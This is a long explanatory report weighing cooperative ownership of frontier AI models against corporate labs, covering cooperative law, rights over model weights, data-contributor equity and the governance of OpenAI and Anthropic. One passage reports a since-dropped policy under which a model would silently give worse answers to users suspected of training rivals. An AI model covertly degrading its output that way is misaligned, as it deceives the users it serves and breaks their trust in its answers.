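# Could cooperatively owned AI models spread control more safely than corporate labs?

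## What a cooperative is and what it would own

A cooperative is an organisation that its members own and govern, usually with one vote each regardless of how much capital they put in. Farmers, shoppers, savers and banks have all used the form, some on a very large scale. If a cooperative owned an AI model, its members would decide how to train it, who may use it and when to switch it off. Today a few companies make these decisions. Furendal (2024), in *Collective ownership of AI*, attributes these decisions to the companies' boards, managers and engineers and, in a formal sense, their shareholders.

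Supporters of cooperative AI hope to spread that power among many more people. Doing so could make the model easier to steal and slower to stop in an emergency, and could make it harder to hold anyone accountable for it. Whether they could avoid these problems depends a good deal on the kind of cooperative they want and what it would own.

### How a cooperative differs from a company

The International Cooperative Alliance (ICA), the movement's world body, adopted its current definition of a cooperative and seven principles in 1995. The ICA's *Cooperative identity, values & principles* describes a cooperative as a voluntary association of persons with a "jointly-owned and democratically-controlled enterprise". Many countries have written all or part of this text into law, according to the ICA's *Learn More about the Statement on the Cooperative Identity*. The Council of the European Union's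 *Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* (2003) created a legal form for cooperatives that work across borders and turned the principles into fairly exact rules.

Voting is the best-known difference. In an ordinary company votes come with shares, so whoever buys most of the voting shares controls the firm. Under the EU regulation each member has one vote, however many shares they hold. Where national law permits, the regulation allows extra votes for a member who does more business with the cooperative, up to five votes or 30 per cent of the total, whichever is lower. Investors who do not use the cooperative's services can together hold no more than a quarter of the votes.

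Members also receive a limited return on their capital, if any, so someone who invests a thousand times as much as a neighbour gains no extra control and no open-ended claim on future profits. The cooperative can then share its surplus according to use. A member who accounts for 2 per cent of the business gets 2 per cent of the dividend, whether they hold one share or a hundred. *Cooperatives*, a joint brief by the International Cooperative Alliance and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, holds that profits from sales to non-members must go into indivisible reserves, which members cannot divide among themselves. On that reading, an AI cooperative that sold most of its service to the general public would have rather little to pay out to its members.

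If members could sell a cooperative that owned a valuable model and keep the proceeds, a high enough offer might persuade them to vote for demutualisation, the conversion of a member-owned organisation into an investor-owned one. Under the EU regulation, however, members who leave have no claim on the legal reserve. When the cooperative closes, whatever remains after it has paid creditors and returned members' capital goes by default to another cooperative or to a purpose of general interest.

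The protection is limited. The regulation requires a cooperative to put at least 15 per cent of each year's surplus into the reserve, but only until the reserve reaches €30,000, and national law may permit a different rule on closure. Founders who wanted to prevent a model from being sold would have to write a stronger restriction into their own statutes.

Even with one vote each, members of many cooperatives take no part in setting policy beyond electing the board, as the International Cooperative Alliance's *Discussion Draft 3* (2026) acknowledges in its commentary on a proposed rewording of the cooperative principles. The new text would say that members "normally" have equal votes, and would let cooperatives with several classes of member choose another democratic arrangement. The 1995 wording still stands, because the congress that will consider the draft will most likely meet in the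 first half of 2028, according to the Alliance's *Draft Changes to Cooperative Identity Statement*.

### Who the members would be

The ILO's *Guidelines concerning statistics of cooperatives* (2018) classify cooperatives by what their members want from them. Members of a worker cooperative want jobs, and the usual example is the Mondragon group in Spain's Basque Country. Members of a user cooperative want its goods or services, as savers do in a credit union. The guidelines also include producer cooperatives, such as those of small farmers. A platform cooperative runs an online platform, and either its workers or its users may own the cooperative.

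A data cooperative holds or manages its members' data and decides with them who may use it. One of the better-known examples is MIDATA in Switzerland, whose members make health data available for research. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) stresses that each person keeps ownership of their data while the cooperative acts as steward of the pool. In a data trust, by contrast, appointed trustees hold legal title to the data and manage it on the contributors' behalf.

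A multi-stakeholder cooperative has several classes of member, each with a share of the votes. The Spanish supermarket chain Eroski, for example, has both worker and consumer members. The ILO applies the label only where no class has a majority in the governing body or an exclusive veto. In a consortium cooperative, the members are organisations. Banks own Swift, the network they use to send each other payment messages. Consortium cooperatives tend to apply the rule of equal votes less strictly. The EU regulation lifts its usual caps on weighted voting for a society whose members are mostly cooperatives, if national law allows.

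The type of cooperative probably matters more than the label. If the engineers of a leading AI lab bought it and gave themselves one vote each, the lab could meet every principle above and still leave control of the model with a few thousand people in similar jobs. A user cooperative would spread control more widely, but it would give no vote to people who are affected by the model but never use it. A consortium of universities or state agencies would give the votes to whoever represents each institution.

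### What there is to own

Furendal points out that AI in general is a set of mathematical and statistical methods, so ownership makes sense only for particular things that people build with them. This report is about owning frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time.

Such a model consists of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between the nodes of an artificial neural network. Developers find those numbers by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey, describes the main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding some kinds of answer and penalising others.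 The finished model is then run to answer requests, which is called inference. The public usually uses a larger system that adds a chat window, web access and filters to one or more models.

Weights are a file, which matters for ownership because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and change it by training it further.

A cooperative might own other parts of this chain rather than the weights. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, treats data, computing power, models, evaluation and energy as separate layers, any of which a community could hold in common. Controlling one layer does not give a community control of the next. A data cooperative can refuse to supply data for training, but once a developer has trained a single large model on that data, members cannot remove their contributions from the weights. *Scaling Participation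 in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that contributors instead supply separate small models that work together. A contributor can then withdraw a model, and the operators can reassemble the system without it. The researchers assembled and ran everything centrally in their experiments, so they did not test collective governance, though the design would allow it.

### Six rights, and who really holds them

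Ownership of a model is a bundle of rights that different people can hold. Some of the decisions those rights allow are much harder to reverse than others.

| Right | What its holder decides | Can members reverse a bad decision? |
|---|---|---|
| To train | Which data, aims and methods shape the model, and whether to build a stronger one | Only by training again |
| To hold the weights | Where copies sit and who can reach them | No, once a copy has got out |
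| To set rules of use | What the model may do, and for whom | Yes, for copies the cooperative runs |
| To grant or refuse access | Who may send requests, and who may receive a copy | Yes for requests, no for copies |
| To shut it down | When inference stops, for one user or for everyone | Yes, by restarting; but a shutdown reaches only the cooperative's own copies |
| To take the income | Who receives what the model earns | Yes, from the next payment on |

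On paper, a cooperative's members could hold all six, but Furendal warns that the people who own something often don't control it. Thousands of people may own shares in a listed company while its managers run it. At Meta, a special class of shares gives the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, control out of proportion to the capital behind it. An undemocratic state can own factories in everyone's name while a small elite decides what they make. A cooperative could have the same problem, since a million members might own a model that a dozen system administrators could copy overnight.

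Custody, the physical and technical control of a model's weights, should be distinguished from the right to vote on their use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers train on rented machines, so an outside company runs the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) draws a comparison with organisations that govern themselves on a blockchain, a shared and tamper-proof digital record. Their votes can change the code directly, because the software carries out the result. For an AI model that runs outside the blockchain, "this link is broken", and somebody with access to the machines has to do what the members decided. Techniques for proving that a developer trained a model as instructed might one day narrow this gap between voting and control, but they are still far from adequate for the most advanced models.

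Access and custody are not fully separate either. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, giving it some of the stronger model's abilities without needing its weights. A member allowed to make many requests could do this with the cooperative's model. The cooperative could later cut off that member's access, but it could not take back what the new model had already learned.

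### Votes, copies and income

People who want to "spread control" of AI can mean three different things, and most disagreement about cooperative ownership depends on which one they mean.

A thousand people could own a model together in different ways. They could keep a single guarded copy and give each owner a vote. No owner could then run the model alone, and a majority could change the rules or stop the model for everyone, provided the people guarding the copy obeyed. If each owner had a copy instead, any owner with enough computing power could run the model for any purpose, and the other 999 could not prevent it. Or one company could keep both the votes and the weights and send each owner a thousandth of the profit, in which case the owners would make money but no decisions about the model.

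Open-weight release spreads copies of a model as widely as possible, since anyone may download the weights. Short of that, developers can open or restrict each component separately, and licences can limit who may use and share them, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. However, a licence is a legal promise about a file that the other party already has. Safeguards can fail against misuse of any model, but misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

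A consortium might find it natural to give each member institution a copy of the model's weights, a middle option between keeping one guarded copy and offering a public download. Suppose that 100 universities each hold a copy and that each independently runs a 1 per cent risk of theft in a given year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent for a single, equally secure site. These figures are invented, and real risks would not be independent, but more sites generally give thieves more opportunities to steal the weights.

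Open-weight releases also limit how much a cooperative can control by guarding its own model's weights. Open-weight models match the abilities of closed ones within "only a few months", according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for deciding each release on demonstrated safety. If that pattern holds, members' votes would govern the use of a given level of ability only until open-weight models caught up. After that, members would still control their own service and its income, but others could run comparable models without their permission.

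### Four tests

A cooperative has to compare well with corporate labs as they are, with whatever outside checks those labs face. Four tests seem to cover most of what the two sides dispute.

How concentrated power is depends less on the number of members than on the size of the smallest group that could use each of the six rights without anyone else's consent. In a corporate lab, that group might be a chief executive and a few engineers. A cooperative improves on this only if the group is larger in practice and the people in it do not all answer to the same faction or funder.

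Security concerns how likely someone is to obtain or change the weights without authority. That person could be an outside thief or an insider, such as a member of the cooperative.

Speed of response is the time between learning of a danger and acting on it, by blocking a user, withdrawing a feature or stopping inference. A vote of the whole membership is too slow for this. The EU regulation requires 30 days' notice of a general meeting, or 15 in urgent cases. A workable AI cooperative would therefore have to give someone emergency powers in advance, and those powers would count against it on the test of concentration unless members could review and withdraw them.

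Accountability means that someone must explain a decision to someone else and face consequences if the explanation is poor. Under the EU regulation, members can demand information at a general meeting about matters on the agenda. The board may refuse if disclosure would seriously harm the cooperative, and this exception could cover much of what members would want to know about how it guards the model's weights. Only members have this right. A non-member harmed by the model has to rely on the courts or a regulator, as with a company.

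## The case for cooperative ownership

People come to cooperative AI from political theory, from organising gig workers and from campaigns to pay writers and artists for training data. They want somewhat different things, but most of their arguments fit into one case:

1. AI models draw on the work of millions of people, most of whom have received nothing for it.
2. A few boards and executives decide how to build and use the models, and everyone else has to live with the results.
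3. Regulators can only react to those decisions, and companies that grow powerful enough can weaken the rules.
4. Owners with votes can take part in a decision before anyone carries it out.
5. The people who contribute to the models, or whose lives the models change, should therefore own them together and have a vote.

Someone whose writing was used to train a model without permission might want only payment, so it takes further argument to show that contributors should get a vote. Furendal examines four grounds for collective ownership, two about justice and two about democracy, and finds that some don't require a change of owner. He also counts state ownership and citizens' investment funds as collective ownership, so even where his arguments succeed, they don't favour cooperatives over those alternatives.

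### Grounds for payment

Some publishers and social media platforms have sold AI developers licences to use their data, but the vast majority of the training data for language models comes from authors who get no compensation (Kandpal, 2025). Licences could work for professional artists. Furendal gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, whose fantasy pictures had an outsized influence on some early image generators because they came with unusually detailed descriptions.

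Licensing works less well for everyone else. One person's data is worth almost nothing on its own, and most people who sell theirs through specialist companies can earn only $5 to $15 a month. Many people also agreed to terms of use long before they had heard of training data. When the programming forum Stack Overflow sold AI developers access to its users' answers, some users complained, and the company pointed to a clause that made the answers its property.

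Furendal therefore prefers to treat the data as a commons, a resource that belongs to everyone and that companies have fenced off. He compares this with Thomas Paine's argument in the 1790s that landowners owed everyone else compensation, which Paine wanted to pay as a grant at the age of 21. A sceptic could object that copying a web page leaves it there for the next person, so any number of firms can use the same data. Furendal replies that the early developers had a uniquely cheap opportunity, because AI-generated text is now filling the web and undermining the businesses that pay people to write. That may be true, but it seems a better argument for charging the early developers than for giving anyone control over them. Furendal accepts that a basic income or a capital grant might be enough to compensate people while leaving the companies in private hands.

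His other argument from justice is about automation. Welfare states depend heavily on taxing wages, so if AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, governments lose revenue just as more people need support. They could tax capital or land instead, but Furendal sees an advantage in ownership because people tend to resent a tax on what they think of as their own income, whereas a citizen with shares in an AI company collects a dividend as an owner. This argument is about which policy voters would accept, and it requires only a right to a model's income, which non-voting shares would provide.

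### Grounds for a vote

The argument from democratic control is different because no payment could resolve the problem it raises. Company boards make decisions that affect the public without a public mandate, and Furendal doesn't think it is enough for the boards' interests to happen to match the public's. He draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that whatever justifies democracy in government also justifies it in business.

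A recent episode illustrates advocates' concern. Anthropic adopted a policy under which its model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system, then dropped it after researchers objected. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski argues that the real problem was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make".

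Voters have some indirect control through the laws their representatives pass, and the claim that regulators only react is too strong. Governments already require approval before companies sell new medicines, and could do the same for AI models. The argument also leaves open who should vote. If everyone affected should have a say, a worker cooperative would not be nearly enough, because people who lost their jobs to its model would have no vote. Furendal similarly argues that nationalising the American companies would leave most of the world without influence.

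For Furendal, the most compelling ground for collective ownership is the danger that AI companies become powerful enough to threaten the institutions that promote justice and democracy. Companies can lobby for weaker rules, but they can also limit a government's choices without lobbying, because ministers won't propose a policy if they fear the country would lose jobs and investment. Redistributing profits wouldn't remove this power, and regulation might fail because the companies could undermine it.

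If AI companies are too powerful to regulate, they are presumably also too powerful to expropriate. The argument therefore works better as a reason to change ownership before companies become that powerful, or to build alternatives that don't need their consent. Furendal wrote in 2024 that the industry was still young enough for such choices.

Some of advocates' examples also have more to do with governments than with who owns the company. *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (Tortorici and Scholz, 2026) describes how Microsoft blocked the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the United States imposed sanctions. This illustrates the danger of depending on one supplier, but an American cooperative would have had to obey the same sanctions.

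The claim that owners can decide beforehand is true only of decisions put to the members. If members only elect the board, they choose the people who decide whether to train or release a model. That would still be better than having no say, though it would give members less control than the claim implies.

### Equity for the people behind the data

One group of advocates tries to combine payment and ownership by giving data contributors a stake in each model. The idea had some early support at Anthropic, whose leaders circulated an internal memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" in the summer of 2021, a few months after the company's founding. The memo later became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors.

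RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from a group that campaigns for new forms of property, describes the memo. The memo predicted that AI companies would become more unpopular but keep taking data, that creators would try to wall off their work, and that governments would then crack down on AI in general. It proposed instead treating a trained model as a kind of company in which contributors hold equity in proportion to what they put in. AI companies would first grant this equity voluntarily, and over time it would become a norm and then a legal right.

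It isn't clear who wrote the memo. An earlier notice, RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's unsealed memo validates data dignity* (2026), named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the author, but the later essay says the author is unknown and that Amodei and others commented in the margins. The memo shows little more than that senior people took the idea seriously. RadicalxChange says no AI company has built such a scheme or publicly proposed one since.

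Anthropic's own position now looks quite different. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 prospectus for a stock market listing defends its use of training data as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge has given final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement for authors who accused the company of pirating their work. They obtained the settlement by suing, and it gives them cash rather than a stake in the model.

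#### How to divide the value

Weyl and Castro Fernandez explain in *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need* that AI companies argue they couldn't pay millions of creators even if they wanted to, because working out what each piece of data is worth would use up most of the value. Exact methods do face this difficulty. One standard measure, the Shapley value, averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With only 30 contributors there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible groups, and an exact calculation would require training a model on each.

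Weyl and Castro Fernandez propose rough estimates for whole kinds of contributor instead. Their method uses two things that developers already measure. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves with more data and computing power, and they indicate how much value there is to share. A simplified version for data is

L(D) = E + B / D^β

where L is the model's error, D is the amount of data, E is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are constants that developers estimate from experiments. From a curve like this they can work out how much worse the model would be with less data. The data mixture, meaning the proportions in which the developer combined different sources, then indicates how to divide the total.

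Suppose, for illustration, that data accounted for $100 million of a model's yearly profit and that books made up 30 per cent of the mixture. Authors as a group would receive $30 million, or $100 each if 300,000 of them shared it equally. The $100 million would depend on a judgement, because the curve measures error and somebody has to decide how much money a given reduction in error is worth. Developers also choose the mixture and know what it was, so contributors would need an auditor they trusted.

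RadicalxChange expects the payments to go mainly to data that measurably improves a model, which would also show people what is worth creating next. This is a sensible way to encourage useful work, but it is hard to reconcile with Furendal's commons, where everyone has a claim whether or not a developer used anything they wrote.

#### A legal right to bargain

A company that paid for its data would be at a disadvantage to rivals that trained on the same material for free. RadicalxChange therefore wants to let contributors bargain together. American antitrust law forbids many such agreements between sellers, or at least discourages them. The proposed safe harbour is a narrow exemption that would let groups of rights holders form joint negotiating bodies, bargain with large AI developers and go to binding arbitration if the talks failed. Congress would not have to set a price or settle the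 dispute over fair use.

The Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which let farm cooperatives bargain together without breaking antitrust law, offers a precedent. Farmers then faced a few large buyers, much as writers and musicians now face a few AI companies. The Trump administration's legislative framework for AI recommends a similar antitrust exemption. Congress may well not act on it, since a comparable bill for news publishers has repeatedly passed the Senate Judiciary Committee but never reached a vote of the full Senate.

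*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that such bargaining would reduce the power of a few AI operators, and urges people who work on AI safety to campaign for it. Contributors' leverage would come mostly from new data, because they can't take back what a model has already learned. Paying for data could also entrench the largest companies. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) warns that licensing has fixed costs that only a few firms can afford. Newcomers could probably manage a share of later profits more easily than an upfront fee, but a cooperative that wanted to train its own model would be a newcomer too and would also have to pay.

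None of this gives contributors equal votes. If votes followed equity, the publishers with the largest archives would have the most, as in an ordinary company. A cooperative's equal votes would prevent this, but advocates of data equity talk mainly about the income. At a RadicalxChange discussion of public stakes in AI, some of them worried that people paid as owners might stop objecting to how companies used AI. The same could happen to contributors with a valuable stake in a model.

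### Votes inside the existing companies

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein propose ways to change who has power inside the companies that already build frontier models, without turning them into cooperatives.

One proposal is to give employees shares with extra votes. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, its employees' shares carried ten votes for each vote of an ordinary share, so employees will probably come to control the board. At an AI lab, this would enlarge the group that could make a major decision, perhaps from a few executives to a majority of several thousand employees. But those employees would own valuable shares and might profit greatly from a risky release. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees may lack the necessary information and can't be relied on to act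 in the public interest, especially when a small elite stands to make a great deal of money.

A stakeholder council would bring in a changing group of outside experts and ordinary citizens. It might hold a seat on the company's board, or have a contract with the company as Meta's Oversight Board does. Separate juries could judge when a model's test results had crossed an acceptable limit. The proposal also allows for councils whose decisions don't bind the company, which would let the public be heard but leave the board in control.

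Purpose trusts and golden shares protect a company's mission instead of spreading votes. A perpetual purpose trust owns a company on behalf of a stated aim, as with the clothing company Patagonia. A golden share lets an outside organisation block company actions that would break certain commitments. Of all these proposals, the golden share seems the most useful in an emergency, because its holder could stop an action without running the company. A trust, however, puts the mission above every group of stakeholders, which is almost the reverse of control by members, and someone has to choose the trustees.

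*Shared Code* comes closest to describing a cooperative when it discusses jointly owned infrastructure. Local newspapers formed the Associated Press as a cooperative in the nineteenth century, and regional banks once jointly owned the Visa payment network. Competitors can trust a shared system more readily when none of them owns it alone. AI companies and their customers could jointly own some parts of the AI supply chain and leave others under different ownership.

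All of this depends on the companies' agreement. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein admit that investors are wary of trusts and that a company's structure is hard to change once powerful stakeholders have settled into it. Under pressure from investors, the online marketplace Etsy gave up on becoming a public-benefit corporation, a company with a legal social purpose.

### Building outside them

In *Cooperative AI?* (2025), Trebor Scholz and Stefano Tortorici argue that calls for transparency and fairness are only "polite suggestions" to boardrooms as long as the same people own the technology. Scholz is a professor at the New School in New York who works on platform cooperatives, and Tortorici studies them at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Italy.

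Scholz and Tortorici want AI cooperatives to form federations that pool money and equipment. Cities and regions would fund cooperative projects and buy from them, and trade unions would campaign for laws that give workers a say in the design of AI. Cooperatives would also invest in community data centres and open-source models. Scholz and Tortorici doubt that cooperatives can do this alone, so they suggest that public bodies could hold non-controlling stakes.

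Scholz and Tortorici have other doubts about cooperatives. AI needs computing power, research and skilled staff, on which the large companies have, in their words, "a near-total monopoly". Cooperatives mostly finance themselves, and those that grow often come to resemble ordinary firms. At Mondragon, for example, most workers are not members. A 2022 study of American worker cooperatives found that white men held a disproportionate share of the capital and the leadership positions. Scholz and Tortorici still think cooperatives are among the few practical ways to build democratic control of AI, but they don't claim that cooperative ownership guarantees it.

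The examples so far also fall short of owning a frontier model. Most of the AI cooperatives that Scholz and Tortorici describe in *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* are large farming cooperatives that use AI in their daily work, such as the Dutch dairy cooperative FrieslandCampina, which uses it for quality control. In November 2026, Scholz was still writing, in Co-operative News' *Co-ops and their allies gather in Bangkok to shape AI*, of the need to turn "scattered experiments" into an economy that people can govern together.

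In *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires*, Tortorici and Scholz argue that cooperatives will stay marginal unless they adopt an openly socialist programme and ally themselves with unions and social movements. They accept that this would split the cooperative movement, large parts of which are not on the left. Such a programme might well bring a small cooperative committed allies. But it looks like a serious handicap for a cooperative that hoped to hold a widely used model on behalf of the public, because users who rejected the programme would have little reason to trust the cooperative more than a company.

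#### Rules for a shared resource

Garrido-Merchán offers a less partisan basis for cooperative ownership, drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom. She studied communities that had shared irrigation systems, fisheries and forests, in some cases for centuries. Ostrom found that many had avoided ruining these resources by making and enforcing their own rules, contrary to an older theory that users would always ruin a shared resource unless a private owner or the state took it over. She also identified eight principles that the lasting communities tended to follow, which Garrido-Merchán applies to AI.

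| Ostrom's principle | What an AI cooperative would need |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A definition of who belongs and what they share, such as a dataset or a model's weights |
| Fair balance of use and contribution | Limits on use that suit local conditions and reflect what members give |
| Collective choice | A way for most people affected by the rules to help change them |
| Monitoring | Auditors of data, model behaviour and energy use who answer to the members |
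| Graduated sanctions | Penalties that rise with the seriousness of the abuse |
| Conflict resolution | Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes |
| Right to organise | Governments that let members set up their own institutions |
| Nested organisation | Small groups within larger federations |

In his assessment, data cooperatives do well on collective choice but lack the computing power to use their data. Public supercomputing schemes supply the machines, but administrators decide who may use them. He concludes that lasting projects will combine several such bodies. One of his examples is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that an open scientific collaboration trained on a public supercomputer. These ratings are his own judgement. He infers which projects will last from how well they fit Ostrom's principles, and he did not track how long they survived.

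Ostrom's principles give a cooperative useful guidance on sharing its service, but little on guarding the model. If members share a limited amount of computing time for inference, a member who takes too much does a little harm, the others notice, and a warning or a small penalty may be enough, as with a farmer who takes too much water. Graduated sanctions, which start small, are of no use against someone who copies the weights, because the first offence may be irreversible. They are also the principle that Garrido-Merchán finds least developed in existing AI projects, which can do little to a member who breaks the rules except expel them.

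### Whether to aim for the frontier

Advocates disagree most about what kind of model a cooperative should own. Scholz and Mark Esposito, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, favour open models and federated learning, in which each organisation trains a shared model on its own data without handing the data over. They point to Apertus, a Swiss language model trained on public infrastructure, and to tools for particular communities and languages. They also want cooperatives and public bodies to own the underlying infrastructure, as American farmers did when they formed electricity cooperatives with federal support in the 1930s. Those cooperatives still supply about 42 million people. But they acknowledge that coordinating on the scale needed to challenge global companies is a formidable problem. The International Cooperative Alliance represents about a billion members, but its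 main role is to speak for them, and it isn't set up to run shared computing systems.

Konwinski thinks that independent researchers have to work at the frontier to matter. He proposes a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. He doesn't say who would own it or how they would vote, so it need not be a cooperative. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would have a smaller budget than the largest labs, but hopes this would push its researchers towards ideas the labs had overlooked.

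Garrido-Merchán adds that a commons competing at the frontier would also take on the labs' energy use, and might have to choose between matching their models and keeping its environmental commitments. By his figures, training GPT-3 emitted about 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with about 25 tonnes for the electricity used in BLOOM's final training run. Both models are old and small by current standards.

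The most compelling argument for cooperative ownership concerns the power of the frontier companies. Members who own a smaller model control their own service and have an alternative if a supplier cuts them off. If enough customers had such an alternative, the frontier companies would lose some of their influence. But the members would still have no vote on whether those companies train or release a more dangerous model.

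A cooperative at the frontier could make that decision for its own model, though not for its competitors'. It would also add another developer to the race and another set of weights for thieves to target. Konwinski argues that wider participation makes AI safer because more researchers can find and correct mistakes. This is plausible for flaws that a developer can fix after someone reports them, but much less reassuring about stolen weights, which later research cannot recover.

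## The case for corporate labs under outside checks

Many people who worry about AI safety would rather leave frontier models with a few companies, partly because nobody can take back a stolen model. Asawa and Gonzalez set out this view in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, though they don't fully share it. Newer models make it easier to find security holes in software and seem increasingly useful to anyone developing a biological weapon, so on this view it would be safer if few organisations could build or run them.

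That argument supports having few labs, and it applies equally well to a single well-guarded cooperative. The argument for companies in particular is that they can raise the money, one chain of command can guard and withdraw a model, rival labs check one another, and governments know whom to enforce the law against.

### Money, command, rivals and law

The claim about money is the easiest to support. Anthropic (2026) priced its November 2026 Nasdaq listing at $83 a share. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the prospectus that the company already had about $131 billion and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

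A chief executive can order engineers to lock down a model's weights or stop serving it without consulting thousands of owners, and a government can give orders to the chief executive. In June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Although Asawa and Gonzalez think the order hurt the economy for debatable gains in safety, the government had a company it could give the order to.

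When labs compete, customers who dislike one lab's rules can switch to another, and each lab has a motive to point out the others' failures.

This argument justifies leaving the models with corporate labs only if four conditions hold. Investors must not be able to push a lab into risking other people's safety. Someone must be able to overrule the lab's leader. Competition must reward caution at least as often as haste, and outsiders must learn of a danger early enough to use the law.

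The claim about competition looks the weakest. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, describes an oligopoly behind the many companies that sell AI applications. Nvidia had 80 to 95 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. Amazon and Google also own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. Google builds its own frontier models too. A lab that depends on a rival for money or machines may be slow to criticise it. The article recommends rules that shape the market in advance, including cooperative governance, because antitrust cases can take years and deal with one abuse at a time.

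Competition can also discourage caution. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will loosen their safeguards as they compete with open-source Chinese models. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Defenders of the labs can reply that a cooperative at the frontier would face the same competitors, so the rules need to bind every developer. This is a good reply, but it makes their case depend much more on outside rules than on competition.

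### How control works at OpenAI

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit arm in 2019. In October 2025 it renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation and turned the business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation's board consists of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seven directors whom the company counts as independent. The Foundation appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time. The Group's directors oversee Altman and his managers.

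Shareholders can remove directors of the Group by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. If votes matched those stakes and the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would have 74 per cent of the votes and need almost 67, so about nine-tenths of their shares would have to be in favour. Microsoft could then block the removal on its own. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

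The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is close to the golden share that the Collective Intelligence Project recommends. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose members include lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, sees a serious weakness in this arrangement. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board. If they think mainly as directors of the business, the Foundation's power to replace the Group's directors means little, because they would have to replace themselves. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". As a safeguard, the chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits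 only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's meetings as an observer, and the company agreed that a second director would do the same within a year. Directors with both roles must also attend annual training on their separate duties.

Even an independent committee would fall short if it couldn't keep up with its work. Its members are part-time directors who have to judge the decisions of a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain calls for the directors to have full-time staff and outside experts, and for OpenAI to publish a 2024 document that apparently defines the committee's powers.

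### How control works at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors come from two sources. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, divides money and votes among five classes of share. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains most of these classes.

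| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of a minority of directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
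| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who hold no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the trust's power over the company's board would grow in stages. According to Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it added the chief executive of the drug company Novartis to the board. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic, so the public has no vote on who represents its interests.

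Trustees held four of the five seats in October 2026: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. One could answer that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, for which judgement about people and institutions may matter more than technical knowledge. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they can't stop a release themselves and would have to rely on the directors they had appointed.

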